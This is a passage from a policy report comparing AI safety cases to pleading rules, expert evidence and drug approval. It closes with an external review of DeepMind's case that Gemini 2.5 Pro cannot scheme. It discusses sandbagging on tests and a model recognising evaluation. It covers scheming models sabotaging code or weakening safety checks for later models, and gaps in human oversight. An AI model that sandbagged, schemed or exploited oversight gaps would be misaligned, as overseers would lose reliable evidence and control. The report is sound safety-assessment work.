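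Justice Scalia agreed with the ruling for Tellabs but thought shareholders should have to show that fraud was more likely than an innocent explanation, not just equally likely. He wrote that if a jade falcon were stolen from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody would say there was a strong inference that B was the thief. The majority replied that it was following the language Congress had chosen. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges compared the two explanations and again let the shareholders proceed. They found it hard to believe that senior managers had made such a series of false statements by honest mistake.

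Under *Tellabs*, the developer would have to address rival explanations for the model's low scores. The testers may have elicited the model's abilities badly, the model may have refused questions it could have answered, or it may have been sandbagging. The developer would have to show that inability explains the scores at least as convincingly as each of these, perhaps by training a copy of the model not to refuse and reporting that an outside team tried hard to raise the score and failed. OpenAI's test of Astra's tacit knowledge showed that the way a developer counts refusals can determine whether a model passes. Even if the developer met this standard, Scalia's falcon is a reason to ask for more than a tie, since an even chance that a model cannot help build a weapon is not very reassuring.

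### When the other side has the facts

Courts demand facts at the start mostly because discovery is expensive. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court cited a report that discovery can account for as much as 90% of the cost of litigation when the parties use it actively. The telephone companies would have had to search seven years of records from many thousands of employees for an agreement that the plaintiffs could not date. A company may settle even a weak claim to avoid that expense. In *Iqbal*, the Court also worried that discovery would take up senior officials' time during a national emergency.

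The *Twombly* dissenters thought judges could keep the cost of discovery down in other ways, for example by first limiting it to whether there had been any agreement at all. The majority doubted this and quoted Frank Easterbrook, a judge with a background in antitrust law, who had argued that a judge always knows less about the case than the parties do and so cannot tell a useful request for documents from an oppressive one.

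The usual objection is that plaintiffs often need discovery to get the facts that courts require before discovery. According to Reinert, critics worried most about claims that depend on the defendant's state of mind, which is usually what the plaintiff knows least about. President Clinton made a similar point when he vetoed the Reform Act. *The New Securities Fraud Pleading Requirement*, by Weiss, reports that Clinton's first objection was to the "strong inference" rule, because he thought it would keep out investors with good claims. The Act also stops discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, as FindLaw's *Recent Developments Under the PSLRA* notes, so investors have to meet the highest standard with what they can find out for themselves.

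Some courts relax the rules when the defendant holds the facts. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), record companies sued anonymous people for sharing music online. The companies did not know the defendants' names, so the federal appeals court in New York allowed them to plead "on information and belief", meaning that they believed their allegations but could not yet vouch for them. But they had listed the songs, the internet address and the time at which their investigators had found the files. The same court had allowed similar pleading in fraud cases in *Wexner v. First Manhattan Co.* (1990), but warned that it did not permit speculation. A plaintiff therefore need not state what only the defendant knows, but she must still say why she believes her allegation. A developer already has the facts about tests it ran itself, so it could not use this excuse for them.

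### Did *Twombly* and *Iqbal* change much?

Lawyers still disagree about how much the plausibility standard changed in practice. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, compared motions to dismiss in 23 district courts in 2006 and 2010. Its study, *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (2011), reported that defendants were filing more of these motions, but that judges were no more likely to dismiss a complaint without letting the plaintiff rewrite it, except in a group of cases about mortgage loans. The study left out prisoners and people without lawyers, who may well be the plaintiffs least able to gather facts on their own.

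A steady success rate can also hide harm to plaintiffs. If defendants win 60 of 100 motions and later win 90 of 150, the rate is unchanged but 30 more plaintiffs have lost. Some plaintiffs will also not sue if they expect a dismissal. In *Locking the Doors to Discovery?* (2012), the economist and lawyer Jonah Gelbach tried to account for these changes in behaviour. He estimated that the new standard had hurt the plaintiff in at least 15% to 21% of the cases that faced a motion to dismiss, depending on the type of case. His estimate depends on a model of how the parties behave, while the Center's counts do not. But the Center counted how judges ruled on motions, so its finding does not show that plaintiffs were unharmed.

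Reinert accepts that dismissals rose in some kinds of case, but his 2025 article examines how the Supreme Court has applied its own standard. He reviewed the Court's opinions since *Iqbal*, along with briefs and oral arguments, and concludes that the justices have mostly gone back to reading complaints generously. He counts only two cases in which they found that a complaint lacked sufficient facts. In one, *Wood v. Moss* (2014), protesters claimed that the authorities had moved them away from the President because of their views. The Court used a map the protesters had attached to their complaint to show that they had been standing where they might pose a security risk.

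His main recent example is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its politics. An appeals court had found an "obvious alternative explanation" for what she did, much as the Supreme Court had in *Iqbal*. The justices unanimously reversed, saying the appeals court should have read the allegations together and drawn reasonable inferences in the NRA's favour, which is close to what Souter had wanted in *Iqbal*.

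Reinert discloses that he represented Iqbal throughout the case and argued it before the Supreme Court, so he is not a neutral observer. His count of the Court's opinions is still useful, but it is better evidence of how the justices understand plausibility than of what happens to an ordinary plaintiff. The Court hears very few pleading disputes. Trial judges decide nearly all motions to dismiss, and courts had cited *Iqbal* more than 360,000 times when he wrote.

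None of this work settles whether plausibility pleading screens out bad claims or mainly plaintiffs who lack information, so *Twombly* and *Iqbal* do not prove that demanding facts early improves claims. The opinions' reasoning is more useful here than their effect on litigation, because it explains why a fact consistent with several explanations does little to support any one of them.

### Expert opinions

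Expert witnesses come later in a lawsuit. An ordinary witness mostly tells the court what she saw or heard, but an expert can give an opinion, for example that a chemical caused a disease. Jurors may be unable to tell whether the opinion is sound, so the judge decides whether they should hear it. The Supreme Court gave federal judges this job in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), telling them to consider, among other things, whether anyone can test the expert's theory and how often the method produces errors. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

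Four years later Rehnquist wrote the Court's opinion in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, a Georgia electrician, had worked for years with transformers whose coolant contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. He developed lung cancer at 37. He had smoked, and the disease ran in his family, but his experts said the PCBs had contributed to it. They relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs.

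They also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers declined to blame PCBs. Another found a rise in lung cancer too small to be statistically significant. A third concerned workers exposed to a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The people in the last study had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court held that he was allowed to. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert" (Latin for "he himself said it"), and may conclude that there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion". Joiner's experts had real credentials and real studies, but they had not explained how those studies supported their opinions about his cancer.

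Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, thought the trial judge was wrong to reject the studies one at a time, because scientists often reach a sound conclusion from several pieces of evidence, none of which would be enough alone. He was right about how scientists work, and a safety case may well combine evidence in this way. But an expert who does so can be asked to explain how the evidence as a whole supports her conclusion, and this explanation matters more the more she relies on the combination.

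An expert who testified that low test scores showed the model could not help build a weapon would face the same difficulty as Joiner's experts, because she would be using a model's answers to test questions to support an opinion about what a person could do with it over months. She could narrow the gap with a trial in which novices using the model did no better at a harmless version of the work than novices without it.

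Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains most of these demands. The side that calls an expert must show that her knowledge will help the jury or judge, that she has enough facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment clarified that this side must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. The committee that drafted it said that many judges had been wrong to let weak opinions through and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give them.

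It also warned experts against claiming more than their methods can support. An earlier note to the rule, from 2000, says that experts who rely mainly on experience can testify, but they must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it. The note adds that a judge can't simply take the expert's word.

Under Rule 702, the developer would have to show that it asked enough questions, that its method of eliciting answers was reliable, and that its conclusion went no further than the results. The claim that the model "cannot help anyone" would almost certainly go too far. Good tests might support the claim that the model gave novices no measurable help with particular laboratory tasks. If the developer relied on its biologists' general impression of the model, the biologists would have to explain what they had seen and why it mattered.

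Before the jury hears any of this, the other side gets to read it. Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the civil rules requires an expert hired for a case to prepare and sign a written report containing:

- every opinion she will give, with the basis and reasons for it;
- the facts or data she considered;
- any exhibits she will use;
- her qualifications, including her publications from the past ten years;
- the other cases in which she testified as an expert in the past four years;
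- what she is being paid.

Under Rule 37, an expert generally cannot testify to anything her side should have disclosed and did not, unless that side had a good excuse or the omission did no harm. The drafters wrote the present disclosure rule in 1993 because earlier disclosures had been so sketchy that lawyers still had to question the expert to find out what she would say. Because the second item covers everything the expert "considered", an expert who looked at ten studies and relied only on the three that helped her must disclose all ten.

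Only experts hired to testify and employees who regularly testify must write the full report. A developer's own engineer would normally have to provide only a summary of her facts and opinions, although she has as much reason as any hired expert to favour the company. An outside tester hired to defend the developer's claim would have to provide the full report. She would have to list all the runs she considered, including those in which the model scored well, explain why she discounted the high scores, and say how much the developer had paid her.

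## How a developer differs from a litigant

No law makes a developer follow the pleading rules when it publishes a system card, so those rules matter here only if the reasons behind them also apply to developers. The argument that they do, which is this report's own, runs as follows:

1. Courts disregard bare conclusions because the other side cannot answer them and the judge cannot test them.
2. A reviewer cannot answer or test a bare assurance that a model is safe.
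3. Most plaintiffs have to write a complaint before they can see the defendant's files, whereas a developer already holds the facts about its own tests.
4. A developer should therefore have to state at least as much as a plaintiff.

"At least as much" means meeting the plausibility standard with facts that would be less likely if the developer's conclusion were false. But developers differ from litigants in several ways, some of which weaken the argument.

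### Why courts exclude bare conclusions

The first premise is only partly true of complaints. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court worried mainly about the cost of discovery. A system card that lacks detail does not force anyone to search their records. If the cost of discovery were the only reason for the plausibility standard, the standard would not extend to developers.

The premise fits the rules on fraud and expert opinion better. A vague accusation would be hard to answer, and an unexplained opinion hard to test, even if lawsuits were free. It is therefore safer to base the analogy on the reasoning behind the expert rules and to treat the plaintiff's standard as a minimum.

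Plaintiffs and developers also seek different things. A plaintiff with a good enough complaint can make a stranger hand over documents. A developer that releases a model exposes strangers to risks they can't avoid by declining the product, such as a cyberattack by someone else who uses it. Developers therefore need to provide more detail about models that could do serious harm, while a short card may be enough for a model that could not.

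### What a reviewer lacks

Courts can accept a brief complaint because the parties can obtain evidence later through discovery. Public readers of a system card have no such way to obtain facts the developer leaves out, so the card itself has to include the evidence.

A reviewer who can ask follow-up questions can start from a shorter document than a member of the public can. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand internal documents from the developers of the most powerful models. Injured people have no clear equivalent, since the EU dropped a proposed directive in 2025 that would have given them access to documents about some AI systems.

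Public readers also usually have nobody challenging the developer on their behalf. A defendant pays lawyers to find the weakest sentence in a complaint, but nobody has that job for a system card. Stein-Perlman and thezvi did some of it on their own websites, but there is no guarantee that anyone will do it for the next card. The developer should therefore do part of this work itself by naming the defeaters it considered and answering them.

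A judge can dismiss a complaint that gives too little detail, but developers have no judge, so a system card with the same fault may have no consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for proof that its safeguards were sufficient. The company had accepted that it needed this proof before releasing a model but had offered none. A low mark from researchers does not oblige a company to change anything. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, reputation is often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is unsettled. But reputation probably deters false statements better than omissions, because a journalist can more easily write a story about a wrong number than about a number nobody published.

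Readers need the same amount of detail to test a claim whether or not there is a judge, but they are less likely to get it without one. They also have reason to discount a developer's confidence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares AI deployment to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The companies keenest to release their models may be those that judge them safest, even if that judgment is irrational. The comparison comes from a discussion of the limits of lawsuits, but if it holds, a developer's belief that its model is safe is weak evidence without the facts behind it.

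### What the developer knows

A developer holds the facts about its own tests. Buhl and colleagues argue that it is more efficient to make developers work out which safety practices are adequate, because they have much better information and expertise than regulators. Some of this knowledge is tacit, so a regulator could not easily obtain it even with a legal right to see every document.

But a safety claim is also a prediction. A plaintiff usually alleges something that has already happened, whereas a developer predicts what a very large number of users, including some criminals, will manage to do with a model over the coming months, perhaps with tools that do not exist yet. The developer does not have those facts, so like the record companies in *Arista*, it can only explain what it believes and why.

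A developer can't fairly be expected to be certain about the future, but it can give the basis for its forecast and say when the forecast would no longer hold. Suppose a developer assumes that better tools will raise a model's score on a hacking test by no more than 10 points in a year. If an outside team raises the score by 15 points after six months, the developer clearly needs a new argument. If the developer had only called the model "safe for release", the same result would have led to a dispute about whether it mattered.

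### When detail does harm

A complaint rarely helps anyone commit a crime, but a system card could if it printed the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or named the step in making a pathogen that the model explained best. This risk reduces how much a developer should publish, but not how much it needs to know or how much it should show a reviewer who has agreed to keep the material confidential.

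Exact statements also attract lawsuits. If a developer writes that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests and its records show 91%, a shareholder can point to the false statement. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is much harder to challenge. Private records carry a similar risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting what their models might do, because an injured person could later use the record to show negligence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on AI and legal fault, gives companies some reason for that fear, since it argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

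Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation protects responsible developers. Their best evidence comes from research on nuclear operators, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. But US law caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, so the finding may not apply to AI. Good records probably help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that did not, which would give companies with the most to hide the strongest reason to write little.

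Fear of lawsuits is a reason to expect less detail from developers, but readers still need just as much. Legislators could change this incentive. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of care. For certain risks, legislators could also make companies pay for harm however careful they were, so companies would gain nothing by staying ignorant of those risks.

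The table sets out this report's own comparison.

| | In a lawsuit | With a system card | Effect on the detail required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Each side can demand the other's records | The public sees only what the developer publishes | More |
| Opponent | Lawyers look for gaps | Volunteers may look for gaps | More, including known objections |
| Judge and sanction | A judge can dismiss a thin complaint | The release usually goes ahead | None, but developers have less reason to supply it |
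| Access to facts | The plaintiff often lacks them | The developer ran the tests | More about the tests |
| Subject | Usually a past event | Future use of a changing system | Less certainty, more about assumptions |
| Danger in the details | Rarely any | Attackers may learn something | Less in public, no less in confidence |
| Risk of being sued over exact statements | Low for what a plaintiff pleads | Higher the more exact the claim | None, but developers have a reason to say less |

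### The case for a lower standard

A critic of this comparison could reply that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People do not normally have to show that an activity is safe before they begin it. The publisher of a chemistry textbook does not have to prove that no reader will make a bomb; anyone who wants to stop the book has to make the case against it. If AI models are like textbooks, a developer that publishes nothing has done nothing wrong, and a system card is a favour to the public. Holding the card to a court's standard would then punish the developers that publish most. DeepSeek's card for V3.2, for example, contained no safety assurances to challenge. If critics attack every unsupported sentence, company lawyers will start deleting such sentences.

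Developers may also be unable to meet the standard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that developers of very advanced models should have to show that risk is below a set threshold, and should follow this rule strictly. Yet it concedes that watertight safety cases for such models may not be possible before training. It quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which said that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". A standard that honest developers cannot meet rewards developers who pretend to have met it.

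Safety cases also take work to document, as Buhl and colleagues accept, and a developer may replace a model within months of finishing the paperwork. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than the developer, so heavy legal burdens could discourage work that would have done more good than harm. The courts' uncertain experience with *Twombly* and *Iqbal* doesn't offer much reassurance either.

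These are good reasons not to demand proof of safety, but weaker reasons to excuse a developer from explaining its conclusions. A developer that cannot show a model to be safe can say so, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4. Explaining a conclusion also takes little work compared with running the tests, which the developer has already done. Critics can fault a developer for silence too, as SemiAnalysis did in its count of Chinese releases.

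The objection that a stricter standard would silence developers still has some merit. As long as publication is voluntary, such a standard will probably lead them to disclose less, though it is hard to say how much less. The textbook comparison is more fundamental because it concerns who should have to prove what.

### Plaintiff, defendant, expert or applicant

The burden of proof depends on which legal role a developer most resembles. Many assurances, such as "The model does not reach the High threshold," read like a defendant's denial of an accusation that the model is dangerous. In court, a defendant can often simply deny an allegation because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and can use discovery to meet it. Someone who suspects that a model is dangerous usually can't get evidence that way. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a woman's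 bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's.

If the developer were treated as a plaintiff, it would at least have to support its claim, but plaintiffs get latitude because they lack the kind of facts a developer has about its own model. The role of expert witness suits the reasoning in a system card, since an expert has to explain how she got from data to opinion. However, an expert gives her opinion to a judge or jury who will make the decision, while a developer gives an opinion about its own model and then decides whether to release it.

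An AI developer seems most like an applicant for a licence, who wants to do something that could hurt other people, knows more about the danger than they do, and has to persuade somebody before starting. Safety cases already put this burden on operators in other industries, such as nuclear and petrochemicals, where Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator must approve the safety case before the operator gets a licence. The textbook's publisher does not carry this burden because society has decided that the danger of most books is small and the danger of censorship is large. People who disagree about the burden for AI developers are often disagreeing about how dangerous the models are.

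In the United States, developers do not need a licence to release a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system would be constitutional and could require a safety case before development begins. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider a licensing system but lists several things they should put in place first. For now, the comparison with a licence applicant is a guide to what a developer should write, but the developer itself decides whether its case is good enough to release the model.

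### What a drug company has to show

American drug law shifted the burden of proof onto companies in stages. Under a 1906 Act, a company could sell a medicine without permission, and the government could only prosecute the company or seize bad products afterwards. While Congress was considering a stricter law, a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. The 1938 Act then made companies apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve each new drug, and companies to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked, in addition to showing that it was safe.

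Expert panels then reviewed about 16,500 claims made for some 4,000 drugs already on sale. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, according to *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), a Supreme Court case that grew out of the review. Many of those drugs may have worked, but doctors had been relying on claims that the makers could not support when asked.

Hynson sold a drug called Lutrexin for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. It sent the panel a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It sent more data later, but the FDA found this inadequate too, withdrew the drug's approval and refused the company a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the agency could refuse a hearing when an applicant's "pleadings" showed conclusively that it could not succeed. The Court itself put the word in quotation marks,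 so the justices had noticed the resemblance to a lawsuit. But a majority thought Hynson had sent enough to earn a hearing, although, like a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss, it had not yet proved anything.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a company seeking approval for a drug must submit "full reports" of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The FDA must refuse approval if the company has not tested for safety by every reasonably applicable method, or if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, so uncertainty counts against the company. Under *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), an FDA regulation on drug trials, the agency will not consider reports that lack the details needed for scientific evaluation. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* also require a company that wants a hearing to supply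 its protocols and raw data.

Under the trials regulation, a company that tries to show its new drug works by comparing it with an established one must explain why its trial could have detected a difference. If both groups of patients do equally well, perhaps both drugs worked, or perhaps neither did and the patients recovered on their own. The requirement suits AI tests particularly well because developers face the same problem. When a new model scores no higher than an older model that caused no trouble, the new model may be no more dangerous, or the test may be too crude to tell them apart.

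"Substantial evidence" is the standard for showing that a drug works, so it corresponds most closely to the standard for claiming that a safeguard works. A developer could support such a claim by running the same attacks with the safeguard on and off. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is closer to a claim that a drug is safe, and calls for testing by every reasonably applicable method, including serious attempts to elicit the ability.

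### The objection that AI has no agreed tests

Drug companies have an accepted way to run a trial, which is to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and the pill they test is the same one they sell. AI developers have no accepted test for whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and users keep finding new ways to use a model after its release. Astra also sometimes recognized that it was being tested, which a pill cannot do. On this view, it is unfair to treat developers like drug applicants until researchers agree on the tests.

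The objection is right about the science, but Congress did not wait for agreement. The FDA took years after the 1962 law to issue minimum standards for drug trials, and it has written that the agency, scientists and industry have debated what counts as sufficient evidence ever since. In February 2026, two senior officials announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Former officials were concerned about how the agency made the change (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Nonbinding draft guidance followed in June. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency would also consider how serious the disease is and whether a second trial would be ethical and feasible.

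Drug law makes allowances for unsettled tests. A company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design of its main trials, and after testing begins the design can change only if both sides agree or the agency identifies a substantial scientific problem. A company can also ask the FDA to waive one of its criteria for a good trial, but it must explain why the criterion does not fit, what it did instead, and why the results are still substantial evidence. If a new test method shows that the evidence for a drug's safety is no longer good enough, the FDA can withdraw approval.

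A developer could write the equivalent of a waiver request in its system card, explaining what test it would ideally run, why it could not run that test, and why the substitute is good enough. OpenAI did part of this for Astra when it stated its hypothesis about laboratory skill. Readers need more of this explanation when the tests are less settled.

Developers cannot model a system card entirely on a drug application, though. According to the Supreme Court in *Hynson*, an application then ran to about 30 volumes and made a stack 10 to 12 feet high. The FDA has staff to read applications, 180 days to decide, and the power to reject them. Public readers of a system card have none of these, so a short explanation like the one in a waiver request would be more useful to them than 30 volumes.

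## What a safety case must state

Like a licence application, a safety case has to state what the applicant wants to do, what could go wrong and why the danger is acceptable. If a part is missing, a reviewer usually gets stuck at a predictable point. The list below is this report's own, but it draws heavily on a review in which outsiders tried to test a real AI safety case and recorded what they could not find.

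### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Buhl and colleagues had suggested that arguments from inability could suit the systems of 2024. They thought developers of much more dangerous systems could argue that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

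DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on stand-in tasks.

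*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument by six people, some of whom had not worked on safety cases before. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from public documents, so DeepMind may well have had some of the missing material in its files.

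The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had set out with John Rushby. The method divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and the reviewer looks for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, at every step. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Since Bloomfield helped to devise the method, the review is not an independent test of it. The team noticed many of the faults on a first reading, a week after studying the method, so a reader with a good list of required contents can probably find many gaps quickly.

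The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They found the case unusually explicit for a public justification for deploying a model, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### The decision and the top claim

A reviewer cannot judge whether the evidence is strong enough without knowing what decision it will inform. Evidence that justifies an experiment on a locked-down machine may be far too weak for a public release. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. The model card cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the decision. But in a later version of its safety framework, DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers each guessed at DeepMind's purposes and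 together listed 14, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

The critics decided to hold DeepMind's safety case to the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, many of their criticisms are about work DeepMind had not set out to do. DeepMind could have made clear which standard applied by stating the case's purpose in a sentence.

The top claim is the statement that the rest of the safety case must support. DeepMind's top claim was that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Its paper often referred to severe harm "via scheming", which is narrower, and its abstract called the models "almost certainly incapable", which is weaker. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed.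 But they could not tell whether DeepMind meant the claim to cover cases such as a person misusing a scheming model.

DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case either. In another paper it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents qualify. A company can reasonably not want to settle that question alone, but without a definition, a reviewer cannot name an event that would prove the claim false. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

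OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does define the term, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times the reviewers'. A model could therefore be safe by OpenAI's definition and unsafe by the reviewers', so readers need to know which definition a developer is using.

### The system, the version and the setting

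A reviewer also has to know whether the developer tested the same system its claim covers. DeepMind did not say whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with the software around it. That software gives the model instructions, memory, tools and permissions, while monitors and people watch what it does. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a system, which had 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

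The difference between a model and the whole system matters especially for situational awareness. A model that seems to have little of it in a short test may gain much more from the instructions, stored notes and files it receives in deployment, so testing the model alone can underestimate the whole system's awareness.

The safety case should also name the model version. DeepMind's diagram refers to "model X" in "deployment Y", although its evidence comes from particular models. Placeholders are useful in a template, but a reviewer cannot check a claim about model X. The reviewer also needs to know whether the claim still applies after the model is updated, and DeepMind did not explain this.

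DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment". The reviewers did not know whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The difference matters because a faulty change to Android could affect billions of people, whereas one to a research tool might inconvenience only a few scientists.

DeepMind's argument also depended heavily on oversight, which is part of the setting. It compared the model to an employee, arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. But DeepMind did not say who checks the model's work, how much of it they read or who can stop the model. The reviewers doubted the comparison because an AI can produce more work than people can check, many copies can make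 the same mistake at once, and people who get too many alerts start to ignore them. The case has to describe what DeepMind's overseers do, because whether these doubts apply depends on it.

### Hazards and routes to harm

A list of hazards shows a reviewer which dangers the developer considered. Without one, the reviewer can check the developer's answers but may not notice a danger the developer missed. DeepMind described how a scheming model could do damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues thought this list was a useful start, but DeepMind had not rated how likely or severe each kind of sabotage was, or argued that the list was complete.

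The reviewers themselves identified some routes to harm. In one, a model makes small changes that weaken a company's safety checks, and a later, more capable model exploits the weaknesses. They rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. In another, staff hand over more and more of their work to a model that isn't scheming, until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. They considered this highly plausible unless oversight is strong. The ratings came from brainstorming and discussion, so they are more useful as reasons to investigate than as estimates of risk. DeepMind could fairly limit a case about scheming to harm caused by scheming, but it should then have excluded other harm from its top claim.

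The hazards also determine how much evidence a reviewer should ask for. Engineers consider how bad the harm would be, how often the system would be in a position to cause it, and whether anyone could step in. DeepMind had not published such an analysis, so the reviewers made their own. They concluded that the stakes were high, though that conclusion depended partly on how widely Google used the model.

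### Warrants and evidence

DeepMind's first premise is a warrant, because it explains why a low score on a stealth test would be evidence about harm. It rests on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only the short comparison with employees.

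Two incidents show that a faulty change can cause major damage without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got into an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

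CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But even CrowdStrike probably would not count under OpenAI's definition, so whether the warrant holds depends partly on the definition of severe harm, which DeepMind left out. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind might answer that staff would soon catch a model that kept causing them, but that would be too late if a single accident can do severe harm.

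DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus for the claim that a dangerous model needs situational awareness. The reviewers read both and found they supported only the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They could discover this only because DeepMind had named its sources.

A case can also leave out the warrant. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize a published outline of an AI safety case that supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence, but no argument connecting the two. A reviewer can check whether the evidence is accurate but has to guess why it should be enough to support the claim.

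To weigh DeepMind's evidence, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmless model would fail the stealth tests 95% of the time and a dangerous model only 5% of the time. After seeing the model fail, a reader who started out undecided should be 95% confident that it is harmless. But if a dangerous model would fail 60% of the time, because the tasks are unlike real work or because it is sandbagging, the same reader should be only about 61% confident. The developer reports the same score in both cases, so it must also explain why a dangerous model would probably have done better.

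The team rated the evidence in words instead of publishing numbers like these, because choosing the numbers is very subjective and DeepMind's tests overlapped. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. For situational awareness, support was also moderate for the claim about the behaviours DeepMind tested and weak for the claim about the ability in general. In both cases, DeepMind's conclusion relied on the broader claim, which had only weak support.

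### Defeaters

If a developer does not say which doubts it considered and what it did about each, a reviewer may spend weeks on a problem the developer has already solved, or wrongly assume that it has solved another. DeepMind itself named several of these doubts, called defeaters, which is more than most developers do. To find others, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step and then criticized each other's work.

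Sandbagging was one of the most serious concerns. Barrett and colleagues complained that DeepMind had not proved that its model wasn't sandbagging. Proof is a lot to ask for, but a developer can say how it looked for sandbagging and how much of its conclusion would still hold if the model had been doing it.

The team also noticed that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. A model that succeeds at it one time in fifty is hard to fit into that argument. If a company ran that model a million times, it would scheme successfully about 20,000 times.

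The reviewers listed doubts and also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. They argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that the dangerous abilities were absent, that DeepMind relied on human oversight without justifying it, and that no set of tests on a finished model is enough without evidence about the organization that builds and runs it. Reviewers have to support a counter-case, just as developers have to support a safety case, so the developer gets something more definite to answer than a general suspicion.

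### Residual risk and who accepts it

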